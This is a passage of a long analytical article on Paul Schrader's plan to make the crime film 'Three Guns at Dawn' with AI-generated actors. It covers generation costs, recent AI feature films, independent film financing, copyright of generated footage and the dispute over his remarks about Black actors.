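Editors then do their usual work, but they can also mask out a bad hand and regenerate only that area, sharpen the image, even out the colour between clips, or cut away just before a face goes wrong. Cutting away early may explain the "frequent quick cuts" that TheWrap's reviewer found distracting in *Dreams of Violets*. According to The A.V. Club's hostile review, *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to*, the finished film still had walls that moved, hands that went wrong and characters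 who changed position between shots.

At this stage, an AI production has one advantage: the director can change finished scenes without bringing back the cast and crew, as an ordinary film would require. Koosha had finished about 30 minutes of his film when he changed the location and story of about 15 minutes of scenes. Schrader made the same point in his May keynote, saying he didn't have to call the actors back. For a director with little money, this may be the most useful thing about the technology.

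### What 95 minutes would cost to generate

A rough calculation shows how far the bill depends on the number of attempts. It rests on these assumptions:

- The film lasts 95 minutes, like *Hell Grind*.
- The average shot lasts 8 seconds, which is Jain's figure, so there are about 712 shots.
- Each attempt produces 10 seconds of video, which leaves the editor a little to trim.
- Generation costs 40 cents a second. This was Google's list price for its Veo 3.1 model, with sound, in late 2025, and newer models may cost more or less.

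The cost is then the number of shots × attempts per shot × 10 seconds × $0.40.

| Attempts per shot | Clips | Video generated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 712 | 2 hours | $2,848 |
| 5 | 3,560 | 10 hours | $14,240 |
| 10 | 7,120 | 20 hours | $28,480 |
| 20 | 14,240 | 40 hours | $56,960 |
| 64 | 45,568 | 127 hours | $182,272 |

Ten attempts at each shot would produce nearly 20 hours of video and cost less than $30,000. At the *Hell Grind* ratio, watching every clip once would take one person more than three working weeks.

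The assumed price can be checked against *Hell Grind*, for which Higgsfield says it spent $400,000 on computing. If the whole film needed as many attempts per minute as its first 25 minutes, the team generated about 61,000 clips at roughly $6.50 each. For 15-second clips, that is 43 cents a second, close to the assumed price. But the $400,000 may not be money anyone paid. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* takes the budget to be what the clips cost, "or would cost", on Higgsfield's own platform.

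At 40 cents a second, the $2,000 budget of *Dreams of Violets* would buy only about 83 minutes of video for a 75-minute film. Koosha must have either paid much less per second, which is possible because he used subscriptions, or regenerated very few shots. The A.V. Club noticed repeated scenes, which would fit with a shortage of footage. The budget also leaves out his months of work and the software he had already developed.

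These sums exclude the script, music, sound mixing, legal fees and salaries. For most productions, paying people to write the prompts and sort through the results will cost more than generating the clips. Even with these expenses, a film like Schrader's could be very cheap by Hollywood standards, which affects how he might finance it.

### The forecast of October 2025

In October 2025 Schrader said that the first AI feature was "only two years away". Hooroo Jackson's *DreadClub*, an animated vampire romance whose pictures, voices and music were all AI-generated, had already come out in July 2024. Jackson made it alone in six months for $405. Schrader was presumably thinking of a film that looks photographed, and several of those came out within about a year of his remark.

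These films are hard to rank because nearly all are billed as the first of some kind. The table lists the makers' own figures for the best-documented ones.

| Film | First shown | Cost, people and time | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict* | July 2024 | $405; one person; six months | Generated |
| *Hell Grind* | May 2026, at an industry event in Cannes | Under $500,000; 15 people; 14 days of generating | Unclear |
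| *Dreams of Violets* | June 2026, Tribeca Festival | About $2,000; two brothers; two to three months | The director's, altered by AI |
| *Sanxingdui* | October 2026, Chinese cinemas | About $1.5 million; more than two years | Unclear |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | December 2026, a Los Angeles cinema | About 31 people; one year | Human actors |

There may have been earlier films of this kind. *The First Realistic AI Film Just Announced Major Distribution Deal*, a press release published in the Tampa Free Press on 1 January 2026, promoted *Moses: Born of Water and Fire*, a 70-minute photorealistic Bible film by David J. Hoffman. The release says only that AI "helped" to create the film, so it is weak evidence that the whole cast was AI. In India, the media company JioStar had already released a full season of an AI-generated series, *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, in 2025.

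*Hell Grind* is the same length as the imaginary film in the calculation. Higgsfield made it with its own models and Seedance 2.0, a model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The film's purpose was to sell the method to Hollywood, as Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* points out. It premiered in Cannes, but not as part of the festival. CGMagazine's *Meet Hell Grind* names a director, Aitore Zholdaskali, and a co-writer, Adilkhan Yerzhanov, but the critic John Bleasdale found nobody credited when he looked the film up in an industry database.

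Higgsfield says the film proves that AI can keep characters consistent for a whole feature. Ruimy (2026), in *'Hell Grind'*, quotes this claim but describes the trailer and opening as more like a tech demonstration than a film, with unnatural character designs, jittery motion and awkward action. He does not complain that the characters turn into other people, which is slight evidence for the company's claim.

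*Dreams of Violets* is closer to what Schrader has in mind, because it is a drama about ordinary people. It follows several residents of Tehran, including a surgeon, a young musician and a boy in a wheelchair, during the killing of protesters in January 2026. *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026), the announcement from Koosha's company, Fountain 0, called the film "indistinguishable" from an independent film with human actors. Reviewers could easily tell the difference. TheWrap described stiff movement and generic expressions, although it thought the film was a worthwhile attempt to get round censorship. The makers could have been imprisoned for filming the story in Iran, so without AI Koosha would probably have had to make the film without these locations, or perhaps not make it at all.

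The Chinese film *Sanxingdui*, a fantasy about a lost Bronze Age civilisation, took far longer. Its makers generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images and more than 100 versions of the whole film, according to Chen's *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday* (2026). That is about 200 preliminary images for each second of the 100-minute film. ChinaTechNews.com's *China Debuts Its First Fully AI-Generated Film* (2026) reported weak advance ticket sales.

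*Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026, ahead of a wide release planned for 22 January. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, calls it the first AI-generated film to get a US theatrical release. Its director, Zack London, built an audience with AI clips under the name Gossip Goblin. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that human actors performed all the voices and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If all 31 people had done so throughout, they would have worked nearly 97,000 hours. The true figure is probably lower, but the film still took far more work than typing a request.

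London's characters are not synthetic performers under the union's definition because they have human voices. Sources disagree about whether every image is generated. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) says that every image is, but Inquisitr mentions a brief "physical appearance" by the musician Grimes, while mxdwn Movies' *AI-Generated Movie Includes Performance By Grimes* (2026) describes her cameo as completely generated. In November the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences ruled the film ineligible for the animated feature Oscar because its rules treat animation as a human craft.

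Professional critics had not reviewed the film by 6 December, when Camp (2026) collected some online comments in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*. One commenter praised the voice actors and felt a real connection with the characters. Another thought the film looked mostly beautiful but got sleepy because the story was so thin. It is unclear whether the commenters had seen the film.

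*Critterz*, a family animation that grew out of a project by Chad Nelson of OpenAI, is often mentioned with these films but is a different kind of production. TechRadar's *This new OpenAI-backed movie has a budget of just $30 million* says it would have human voice actors and original artwork, and that its makers hoped to finish it in nine months instead of the usual three years. They aimed to premiere it at Cannes in May 2026, according to No Film School's *OpenAI Is Making a Feature-Length Animated Movie*. That month, a sales company was introducing the film to buyers at Cannes and Screen Daily still described Nik Kleverov as directing it, so the schedule seems to have been optimistic, even with $30 million and OpenAI's support.

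Experienced directors have been slower to show finished work. Roger Avary, who shared an Oscar for *Pulp Fiction*, has announced three AI films, and Chuck Russell, the director of *The Mask*, has announced two. Their interest suggests that other directors share Schrader's enthusiasm, but announcements aren't evidence that AI-generated actors can hold an audience's attention.

Schrader's two-year forecast therefore came true early if a feature only has to be complete and look roughly photographic. If he meant a drama that critics would judge by the same standard as his other films, nobody had made one by early December 2026, when the forecast had ten months left.

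### The hybrid alternative

*The Old Stories: Moses*, a biblical series with Ben Kingsley, was the year's most striking production for speed, and it still used human actors. It took three weeks to prepare and one week to shoot, in March 2026, and the first two episodes were on Amazon Prime Video by May. The series has no connection with Hoffman's film.

The actors performed on a stage surrounded by large screens. Earlier series such as *The Mandalorian* used similar stages, but their artists needed months to prepare the scenery. On *Moses*, generative AI could change the time of day or add background characters in almost real time, and it also rendered actors whose movements the crew had captured. The production saved money on desert locations, sets and travel, not by replacing Kingsley. The director, Jon Erwin, said the series employed 600 people in Los Angeles. Asked about Schrader's call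 for an AI protagonist, he disagreed and called collaborating with the actor his "line in the sand".

Other hybrid films also keep human actors and cut other parts of the production. The producer Ryan Kavanaugh told the same conference that AI had reduced the budget of Doug Liman's thriller *Bitcoin*, with Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot, from $150 million to $70 million. *As Deep as the Grave* is an exception. bdnews24.com's *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) reports that the film uses AI to recreate a younger Val Kilmer, though the result is a digital replica of a real person.

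*Moses* never tried to use AI actors in the leading roles, so it isn't a fair test of them. But it weakens the practical case for them. If a production can save most of its time and travel while Kingsley still plays the scene, replacing him too saves only his fee and the need to work around his schedule, and it puts the performance at risk. Schrader would reply that he couldn't get the actor he wanted.

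### What *Three Guns at Dawn* would require

Schrader's three brothers will presumably spend a good deal of the film talking, and no AI film on record so far closely resembles that. *Hell Grind* has demons, *Sanxingdui* has a vanished civilisation, and *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is an anthology of four stories, one of which includes a fight to the death between a man and a mollusc. Viewers will probably notice mistakes in a human face more readily than in a creature like the mollusc, because they have watched faces all their lives.

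Rottenberg reported in August 2025 that filmmakers were adopting AI tools most readily in horror, science fiction and fantasy, and that the tools were weaker at human drama and sustained character arcs. The models have improved since then, but in May 2026 Ruimy had still not heard of a filmmaker willing to make a character-driven drama with AI. *Dreams of Violets*, which opened a few weeks later, is the closest to one, but it moves among its characters and none of them has to carry a long scene.

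The poor reviews of that film are weaker evidence about Schrader's chances than they seem, because Koosha was a first-time director with $2,000. London had a large team and a year, but he set his film in a strange world and used human voices. No film has yet combined an experienced dramatic director, a proper budget and realistic generated leads, so earlier films cannot show that one would fail.

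Conversations would be difficult, because the camera spends much of its time on the person who is listening. If a policeman realises halfway through a sentence that his brother is lying, his face has to change slightly on a particular word. A prompt can describe this change, but a generic look of suspicion will not do, and TheWrap's reviewer saw generic expressions. The performance also has to develop over the whole film, so that the way he looks at his brother in the last scene recalls the first.

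Shots of all three brothers together would take many more attempts than shots of one. If a model gets each brother's face and reaction right in half of its attempts, and its errors are independent, a shot of one brother will take two attempts on average. A shot of all three will come out right only one time in eight, so it will take eight attempts on average, and more if their eyelines and the level of whisky in the glasses also have to match the previous shot. An unbroken two-minute take would be harder still, because it would run well past the usual length limit for a clip.

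Some features of the genre would help. A conventional dialogue scene shows one speaker at a time, in short shots from a few fixed positions, which suits the software. Deep shadow is also acceptable in noir, and a half-dark face has fewer details to get wrong. But the audience must always know where each man is and what is in his hand, particularly when the men are trying to kill each other. Characters who change position between shots, as they did in *Dreams of Violets*, would ruin such a scene.

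The most reliable way to get the timing, the glances and the listening would be to hire three unknown actors, film them playing the scenes together, and generate new faces over their performances. Schrader would have to find three actors willing to have their faces replaced.

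## Financing a film without stars

By Schrader's later account, *Three Guns at Dawn* did not lack willing actors, only "BANKABLE" ones, as he put it in the letter to MovieMaker that Giacomazzo quotes. His argument for using AI actors instead seems to be this:

1. The film needed stars only to attract money.
2. AI actors make the film much cheaper.
3. A film that cheap can find money without stars.

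### How a name brings in money

An independent producer usually has to raise the whole budget before shooting. In *The Pre-Sales Fantasy*, Wehinger (2026) says the producer begins with a package of script, director and proposed cast. A sales agent, who sells the film's rights abroad, then uses comparable films to estimate what distributors will pay. The producer should set a budget only after getting this estimate.

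A distributor who likes the package may sign a pre-sale, a contract to buy the rights for one country or region before the film exists. The distributor promises a minimum sum, most of it due when the producer delivers the film. To pay the crew before then, the producer takes the contract to a bank, which lends most of its value and later collects from the distributor. The bank normally also wants a completion bond, a guarantee from a specialist company that the producer will finish the film or the bank will get its money back.

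A distributor buying a film before it is shot can't see any scenes, but can look up how an actor's last few films sold. In late 2025, sales agents were trying to pre-sell enough territories on films starring Jason Statham to complete their financing before shooting in 2026, according to The Ankler's *Indies’ New Foreign-Presale Rules*. Foreign pre-sales are now reliable only for cast-driven films in a few genres, including thrillers, according to *The New Rules of Indie Film Financing* (Wehinger, 2026). A crime story about murderous brothers is in the right genre but still needs the cast, so Schrader's account of his difficulty is believable.

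Even so, many films get little money this way. Screen Australia, the government film agency, found that 96% of applications had an agent for sales outside Australia, but only 48% of those agents had promised a minimum sum upfront. Most of the promises for films were below $500,000, presumably in Australian dollars, and they tended to rise with the budget.

Stars also bring risks. *How Independent Producers Are Securing Film Pre-sales Financing Faster*, a blog post by Vitrina, a company that sells market data to producers, warns that a pre-sale contract may name the lead actor as an essential element, which lets the distributor cancel if the actor drops out. If a film depends on three stars and each has a 10% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one is 27%. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) says that AI actors also let a studio avoid the risks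 of injuries, quarrels on set and damaged reputations.

Schrader has his own reason to dislike this system. The producers of *Dying of the Light* (2014), a thriller with Nicolas Cage, sold the distribution rights without his knowledge. He wanted more time and money to improve the film, but the sale had left them little reason to pay for more work.

### A budget with and without stars

The sums in this table are invented but realistic for a 95-minute crime film. The tax incentive is money that a state or country returns to producers who spend their budget there.

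| | Three stars | Three unknown actors | AI actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for the leads | $1.5 million | $0.1 million | $0 |
| Everything else | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $0.75 million |
| **Total budget** | **$5 million** | **$3.6 million** | **$0.75 million** |
| Bank loan against pre-sales | $2.2 million | $0.2 million | $0 |
| Tax incentive | $1 million | $0.8 million | $0 |
| **Left for investors to pay** | **$1.8 million** | **$2.6 million** | **$0.75 million** |

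Dropping the stars from an otherwise unchanged film makes it harder to finance. The producer saves $1.4 million in fees but loses $2 million in loans and $200,000 in incentives, so investors have to put in $800,000 more. If the pre-sales were as small as many of the Australian ones, the producer would lose less by dropping the stars, and they might not be worth their fees.

The AI version needs the least from investors, so Schrader's argument works on these figures. It costs $2.85 million less than the version with unknown actors, and nearly all of that saving comes from having no shoot, and so no locations, lighting crew, trucks or hotel rooms. No more than $100,000 of it comes from the leads. The union minimum for a film actor was about $4,326 a week in the year to June 2026, so three unknown leads would cost about $52,000 for a four-week shoot, before pension and health contributions.

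This weakens the case for AI actors in particular. Directors have long made features with unknown casts for under $1 million, and Schrader shot *Oh, Canada* in only 17 days. He could cast the lesser-known performers he says he could have found, shoot in a few rooms and perhaps generate the streets of Los Angeles behind them with AI. *Bitcoin* also kept its stars, so the savings claimed for it did not come from replacing them.

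A small budget also doesn't make the film easier to sell. Without a pre-sale, investors find out whether a distributor wants the film only after the producer has spent the money. A distributor must then pay for trailers, posters and advertising, which can easily cost more than $750,000, even with an artificial cast. Stars also help promote a film by giving interviews and walking red carpets. Only acting that humans have demonstrably performed can compete for an Oscar, as Hannan notes, so the distributor could not build a campaign around an acting nomination either.

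Schrader can attract some publicity himself. His remarks in Venice made headlines in several countries for a film with no announced budget. It is much less clear that people who read about the film in September 2026 would buy a ticket a year or two later.

### Investors like the word "AI"

The best-known testimony that AI can attract investors in place of a star comes from Roger Avary, who co-wrote *Pulp Fiction*. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that getting a traditional film made was "almost impossible", but that once he built a technology company for AI films, "money gets thrown at it". Parkel's *Pulp Fiction co-writer says it was ‘impossible’ to sell his movies* reports that the company, General Cinema Dynamics, had three films in production with its partner, Massive AI Studios. Avary promised a family Christmas film in cinemas that winter, a religious film for the following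 Easter and a romantic war epic. There was no sign of the Christmas film's release by early December.

Avary also said that AI had cut the cost of a minute of film from $1 million to $5,000. At those rates, the cost of a 95-minute feature would fall from $95 million, the budget of a large effects film, to $475,000, which is close to what the makers of *Hell Grind* say they spent. The hypothetical $5 million crime film costs about $53,000 a minute, so Avary's $5,000 rate would cut Schrader's costs by a factor of roughly 10, compared with 200 for the $95 million film.

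Avary's investors put money into a technology company. A share in such a company could be worth a great deal if its methods spread, even if its first three films flop, whereas a share in one film pays only if that film sells. The A.V. Club's *Pulp Fiction's Roger Avary said "AI" and got funding for three movies* reports that venture capitalists put over $200 billion into AI in 2025 and that some people call the industry a bubble. Avary's experience is good evidence that some of this money was reaching filmmakers, but weak evidence that anyone expected to profit from the films. The money could disappear quickly if investors lose interest in AI.

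AI companies have also paid for films directly, as Higgsfield did with *Hell Grind* and the AI startup Fable Studios with *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. Such a company could finance *Three Guns at Dawn* as a demonstration, and would get the writer of *Taxi Driver* to vouch for its software. The project would then still depend on a bankable name, Schrader's. A first-time director with the same script and AI actors would probably have a much harder time raising the money.

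*Gods Don't Give Gifts* had another substitute for stars in its director's online following. Zack London has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers, and his producer, Edward Saatchi, puts London's total views at over a billion, Inquisitr reports. Saatchi compared the opportunity to *Iron Lung*, a hit that a YouTuber distributed himself. A large following, much like a star, shows cinema owners in advance that many people already like something about the film. Schrader has a reputation among critics and an active Facebook page, but no online following on that scale.

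Cinemas have been warier of AI than investors have been. Saatchi told The Hollywood Reporter that his team calls the film animation when presenting it to cinemas, because the first step is to make them comfortable. He also stresses to sceptical cinema owners that people wrote and made it. Some large chains have agreed to show it. Avary, by contrast, raised his money by emphasising AI. A producer may therefore need to emphasise AI to investors and play it down to cinemas, which would be difficult for Schrader because he has already told the press what he is doing.

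### Extras at $180 a day

In his May keynote, Schrader said he had been watching *Wicked* on a plane and wondered why studios pay extras $180 a day when they look "so plastic anyway". He said the production has to clothe and feed them and listen to them complain about the heat. "Why don't we just make them?" he asked, according to Westfield.

His figure is about right. In May 2026 the union rate for a background actor was $224 for eight hours. A non-union extra on the Los Angeles minimum wage of $17.87 an hour would have earned about $143.

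Suppose a production hires 200 extras for a day. Their wages at the union rate come to $44,800, and contributions, costumes, meals and transport might bring the total to $70,000. If the crew films 20 shots that day, the crowd costs $3,500 a shot. Generating a crowd shot at 40 cents a second, with 64 attempts of 10 seconds each, costs $256. Even if a specialist then spends a full day, at $600, fitting the crowd behind the filmed actors, the shot costs $856, about a quarter of the cost with extras.

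Few productions that want to save money would hire 200 extras. Effects companies have filled battlefields and stadiums with digital crowds for more than twenty years, and a common method is to film a small group several times in different positions and combine the shots. Thirty extras cost $6,720 a day in union wages. AI saves far less compared with this method than with hiring the full crowd, and the extras near the camera, who have to react to the leads, are the hardest to generate well.

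Large productions have the most to gain from AI extras. Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the TV show *Shark Tank* who acted in *Marty Supreme*, has argued that they could save millions of dollars, Hannan reports. Two million dollars would pay the wages of 150 union extras on each of about 60 shooting days, so savings of that size are possible on a big period film, especially when costume costs are included. On a 17-day shoot with 20 extras a day, the wages come to about $76,000. The union's chief negotiator pushed for penalties that would cancel out any saving from synthetic performers.

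In an all-AI film, a shot of a full bar costs about the same as a shot of one man, because video generation companies charge by the second. The bar may need more attempts, since more faces and hands can come out wrong. Schrader's remark about extras is therefore stronger than his argument about leads. Replacing extras loses no financing, because nobody pre-sells a film on the strength of its extras.

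### Who would own the film

Before paying, a distributor checks the chain of title, the documents that prove the producer owns every part of the film. Problems with these documents are among the most common reasons pre-sales fail, according to Vitrina. The unresolved sale to Netflix may already be such a problem for *Three Guns at Dawn*. The use of AI adds another, because some of the images might have no copyright owner under US law.

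US copyright protects only what a human has created. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld this rule against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his software as the sole author of a picture. Schrader's case would be different, because he would be giving the software instructions. But the US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with current systems, typing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of the result, because the system determines too much of how the prompt becomes a picture.

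Under the US Copyright Office's reasoning, entering many prompts does not make someone the author of what an AI generates. In 2023 the Office refused to register a picture by Jason Allen, who said he had entered at least 624 prompts, because he would not disclaim the parts that an image generator had made. By the same reasoning, a director who picks the best of 64 generated versions of a wince is not the author of that version. Allen took the Office to court.

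A whole film is in a better position than a single clip, because people will have made many other decisions about it. The Office followed the same approach in 2023 with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova. It protected the text and the arrangement of the pictures, but not the generated pictures themselves. Applied to an all-AI film, its approach would probably work out as follows:

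| Part of the film | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Script and dialogue | Protected if a person wrote them |
| Selection and order of the shots | Protected |
| Music and voices | Protected if people composed and performed them |
| A clip made from a typed prompt | Not protected |
| A clip made from filmed acting or drawings | Protected as far as the human work is still visible |
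| A generated clip that an artist has altered | Only the artist's changes |

Someone who put the whole film online without permission would be copying the dialogue and the editing, and the owner could sue. This covers most ordinary piracy, so the common claim that nobody can own an AI film is wrong. But a rival could probably legally take a silent shot of the policeman looking out of a window and use it in an advertisement. Producers sell films country by country, and other countries may decide differently. In 2023, a Beijing court recognised a user's copyright in a generated picture.

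The production methods that save the most money give the weakest copyright. The cheapest is to type a description and accept the result, which leaves Schrader owning the least. If he films actors and generates new faces over their movements, he spends more but can claim copyright in what remains visible of their filmed performance.

Buyers have been cautious but have not refused outright. In its 2025 guidance, Netflix asks its production partners to disclose any planned use of generative AI. It considers the use low-risk if, among other things, the generated material will not appear in the finished film and does not replace actors' performances without consent. *Three Guns at Dawn* does not fit that description, because its entire cast would be AI-generated. Its producer would need either Netflix's written approval, if Netflix still held the script, or a buyer with looser rules.

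Insurers are more likely to worry about other people's copyright than about the producer's. Distributors generally require an errors and omissions policy, which covers claims that the film copied someone's work or used their likeness. A generated face may resemble a real person unknown to the production, and a model may reproduce something from its training footage. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney over this kind of copying in June 2025. An insurer will therefore want to know which model the production used, under what licence, and with what prompts. Insurers do not publish what they would charge for an all-AI feature, but a premium that would be trivial for a $50 million film could strain a $750,000 budget.

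### What an unknown AI star is worth

In his keynote, Schrader imagined a generated star whom audiences would pay to see again. The business idea behind this is sound. When a human actor becomes famous, producers compete to hire them, and much of the value of that fame goes to the actor as higher fees. A studio that created a popular AI star could keep that value and make four films a year with the character.

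But the studio would only partly own its AI star. It could register the character's name as a trademark and keep the reference pictures and training files secret. Copyright can also protect a distinctive character who appears in a series of scripts. The face is harder to protect if it came from a prompt. Laws that let people control the commercial use of their likeness wouldn't apply, because the face belongs to no real person. A competitor could generate a very similar man and give him another name. Disney had a much stronger claim to Mickey Mouse, because people drew him. A studio planning to use an AI star for years would do well to pay an artist to design the face.

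A newly created AI star has almost no value for financing. It has no previous film whose earnings a distributor can look up, and any other company can make an equally handsome unknown in an afternoon. The studio has to make the character famous at its own expense, whereas a human star is usually already famous from films that other companies paid for. If one new character in 20 catches on, and each needs a $750,000 film to introduce it, the studio will spend $15 million to find one star, less whatever the other films earn.

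The AI actor Tilly Norwood became famous quickly, but through a backlash that most studios would not choose. Parkel recalls that when talent agencies reportedly took an interest in the character in 2025, the actor Melissa Barrera said she hoped every actor with the agent responsible would leave. Tilly Norwood is now better known than most working actors, but no distributor is publicly known to have bought a film in advance because it featured this or any other AI actor.

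AI actors therefore "need not be bankable" in the same sense as unknown human actors. A producer can hire either for a film cheap enough to be made without pre-sales, but neither will help to finance it. The AI actors playing the three brothers would have no existing audience. A sequel may be difficult because the brothers spend the film trying to kill each other, but the same generated actors could play other characters in later films.

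## The dispute over the Black characters

In a September interview with The Playlist, Schrader claimed that AI actors can take roles human actors have refused. By his account, "no Black actors wanted to play in a movie" without any good Black people in it. "But then AI came along, and I didn't need Black actors," he said.

### The reactions

Boots Riley, the director of *Sorry to Bother You*, called the claim that Black actors would not play criminals "a f*cking lie", Giacomazzo reports. In Riley's own recent comedy, *I Love Boosters*, Keke Palmer, Naomi Ackie and Taylour Paige play thieves who loot designer stores and resell the clothes cheaply to their community (Mensah, 2026, *I Love Boosters director Boots Riley reveals why he moved away*). Schrader replied that Riley's "fun-loving shoplifters" were nothing like a corrupt policeman, a drug lord and a serial sexual predator.

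Schrader is right that the roles differ, since Riley's thieves are the heroines of their film. But Black stars have played characters like two of his three brothers. Denzel Washington won an Oscar for playing a corrupt policeman in Antoine Fuqua's *Training Day*, and Idris Elba became famous as a drug dealer in *The Wire*. The third brother, a serial sex offender, is harder to cast because white Americans long portrayed Black men as a sexual threat to white women, and mobs used that accusation to justify lynchings. A Black actor willing to play a drug lord might well turn down that role, so Riley's denial is more convincing for the first two brothers than for the third.

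Riley had already criticized the technology. When Martin Scorsese became an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs in June, Riley wrote that a trillion dollars of spending on generative AI was not "changing film yet", according to TheWrap's *Boots Riley Dresses Down Martin Scorsese for Endorsing AI Company*.

Several critics accused Schrader of racism, and most of them also doubted his story. The A.V. Club thought plenty of actors would take any part, let alone one in a crime film by the writer of *Taxi Driver*. Gizmodo's *Paul Schrader Would Rather Use AI Than Just Not Be Racist* pointed out that even the Daily Wire, a conservative media company, finds people to play the crude stereotypes in its films. Donaldson (2026) argued in *Paul Schrader's AI Love Takes a Very Gross Turn* that Black actors would have flocked to a good script, so this one must be bad. She also accused Schrader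 of responding to a refusal by erasing the actors' autonomy.

Film Stories' *“AI came along, and I didn’t need Black actors” says Paul Schrader* took the refusals at face value. It said Schrader should have asked whether something in the script had put off the people it depicted. It also raised the concern that filmmakers would use AI to replace performers from marginalised groups or, worse, to tell stories those groups would not want to promote.

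The two main criticisms are hard to reconcile. The charge that Schrader ignored a warning depends on believing his claim that Black actors objected to the script. If none did, he isn't overriding anybody's judgement of it, although he may still be giving a poor excuse for not hiring anyone.

### Two accounts of the casting

Schrader's letter to MovieMaker changed the explanation within days:

| | To The Playlist | To MovieMaker |
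|---|---|---|
| Who could not be cast | Any Black actors | Three "bankable" actors, first Black and then white |
| Reason | The story had no good Black characters | Not enough famous names signed on |
| What AI offers | Performers for refused roles | Performers who need no reputation |
| The brothers | Originally Black | Rewritten as white |

The accounts may describe the same events. Producers usually offer leading roles to a few well-known people through their agents, so "no Black actors" could have meant no Black stars. In that case, Gizmodo's point about the Daily Wire does not contradict the claim, because the Daily Wire's casts would not have attracted financing for Schrader's film.

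Failing to sign three stars is also weak evidence of whether actors found the script offensive. Suppose ten Black actors are famous enough and right for the parts, and each has a one in five chance of accepting, independently of the others. The chance that at least three accept is about 32%. If each has a one in 20 chance, it falls to about 1%. But if 1,000 lesser-known actors each had a one in 20 chance, about 50 would accept. Real stars don't decide independently, since one famous name can attract others, but a script could easily fail to get three of them even if plenty of other actors wanted to be in it.

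Schrader's first explanation, the absence of good Black characters, can't be the whole reason if white stars also turned down the white version. They may have disliked the fee, the script or the sex-offender role. Donaldson suggests some actors may not want to work with Schrader, and mentions a sexual assault accusation that became public in April 2025, which Schrader's lawyer denied. But she says he has had no recent trouble with casting, and *The Basics of Philosophy* has several well-known actors.

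Schrader is the only source for the refusals in this coverage. None of these reports quotes Fuqua, Netflix or an actor who read the script. Even so, the Black Information Network's *Director Turns To AI After Black Actors Refuse Film* (2026), which the Chicago Defender reprinted, treated his account as fact and said he was using AI to bypass "concerns raised by Black actors".

Fuqua could settle part of this, because he was the producer at the time Schrader says they were looking for a cast. The reports disagree about why he left. Donaldson says Fuqua dropped out when Schrader decided to commit fully to AI, which would suggest that he objected to it. The A.V. Club reports that Fuqua left before Schrader turned the film into an AI project.

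### Whether the brothers will be Black

Schrader's conflicting remarks do not settle this. Donaldson and The A.V. Club describe the film as a story about three Black brothers. Schrader made the white version while he was still looking for human stars, and he had no need to keep that change once he stopped looking. His first description of the AI version, as The A.V. Club reported it on 4 September, does not mention the brothers' race.

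If the film's characters are white, no Black performer has lost a part to a generated Black character on this film. But Schrader would still have said that AI freed him from needing Black actors, and other producers could act on that claim.

### What Schrader thought in 2023

Schrader had worried about the characters' race long before he mentioned AI in connection with this film. "Is this cultural appropriation?" he asked in the December 2023 Le Monde interview, which The Playlist quotes in English. Fuqua had reassured him, but as the film's producer, Fuqua had an interest in its going ahead.

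Schrader remained "divided". He said that when he made *Blue Collar* in 1978, there were few Black filmmakers, and giving Black actors leading roles counted as progress. Now there were hundreds, so he thought it would be more appropriate to direct the film with a Black man. Both points are fair, although having hundreds of Black directors does not mean that they get many of the jobs. That same year, World of Reel reported on a study of 1,600 films in which Black directors made up a single-digit percentage of the total. Schrader said on Facebook that he disliked the thinking behind such studies.

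He was also impatient with the argument, complaining that some people would no longer accept Bradley Cooper as a Jewish or gay character. He asked what the problem was when men played women and Black characters in Shakespeare's day. But Shakespeare's companies were all male and, as far as anyone knows, all white, so they had no Black actor to pass over when they cast a white Othello. Schrader would be choosing a generated actor in a city with many Black actors.

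Schrader first wanted Fuqua, who is Black, to direct the film, then considered a Black co-director. By September 2026, his quoted remarks mentioned no co-director. He may still hire a Black co-director, which would answer some of the criticism.

### An actor's refusal as a check on the script

An actor who turns down a part gives up a fee and perhaps a chance to work with a famous director, so a refusal is better evidence of a problem than a complaint from somebody with nothing at stake. If enough actors refuse, the producer has to change the script, offer more money or abandon the film. With AI actors, the producer can make the film without changing the script or offering more money.

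Actors also refuse parts to protect their own careers. Gus Van Sant, who tried to make *Brokeback Mountain* before Ang Lee did, has said that Leonardo DiCaprio, Brad Pitt, Matt Damon and Ryan Phillippe all turned him down. Lee's 2005 film is now widely admired. The refusals delayed a good film about two gay men and seem to have protected only the actors.

Colleagues other than actors can object too, as happened with *Taxi Driver*. In Schrader's original script, the men the hero shoots at the end were Black. Schrader has said that Scorsese and the producers thought this would be an incitement to riot, so the characters became white and Harvey Keitel played the pimp. A director who generates a film with a few technicians will have fewer people to give him such warnings, and the technicians may know little about drama or be reluctant to argue with him.

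In 2024, the artist Arthur Jafa, who is Black, restored the characters' original race by reworking the shooting scene so that Black performers replaced the white men. He used digital effects but also hired Black actors.

Schrader's best defence is that other storytellers need nobody's permission to invent a character. Richard Price, a white novelist, wrote about young Black drug dealers in *Clockers* without having to persuade any to take part. William Styron, also white, wrote a novel in the voice of the enslaved rebel Nat Turner, and in 1968 ten Black writers published a book attacking it. Readers could compare the two and decide. On this view, the public should judge *Three Guns at Dawn* after seeing it, and a few stars should not be able to stop it from being made. Those stars don't represent other Black people, and they could just as easily block a Black director who wanted to film an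 unflattering story.

That is a good argument against giving actors a veto, but it is less persuasive as a reason for using AI, because in practice actors as a group have no veto. A producer who can't get a star can approach someone less famous, so actors can block a film only if it depends on a few stars. Schrader says he could have found Black performers, and the AI version no longer needs famous ones.

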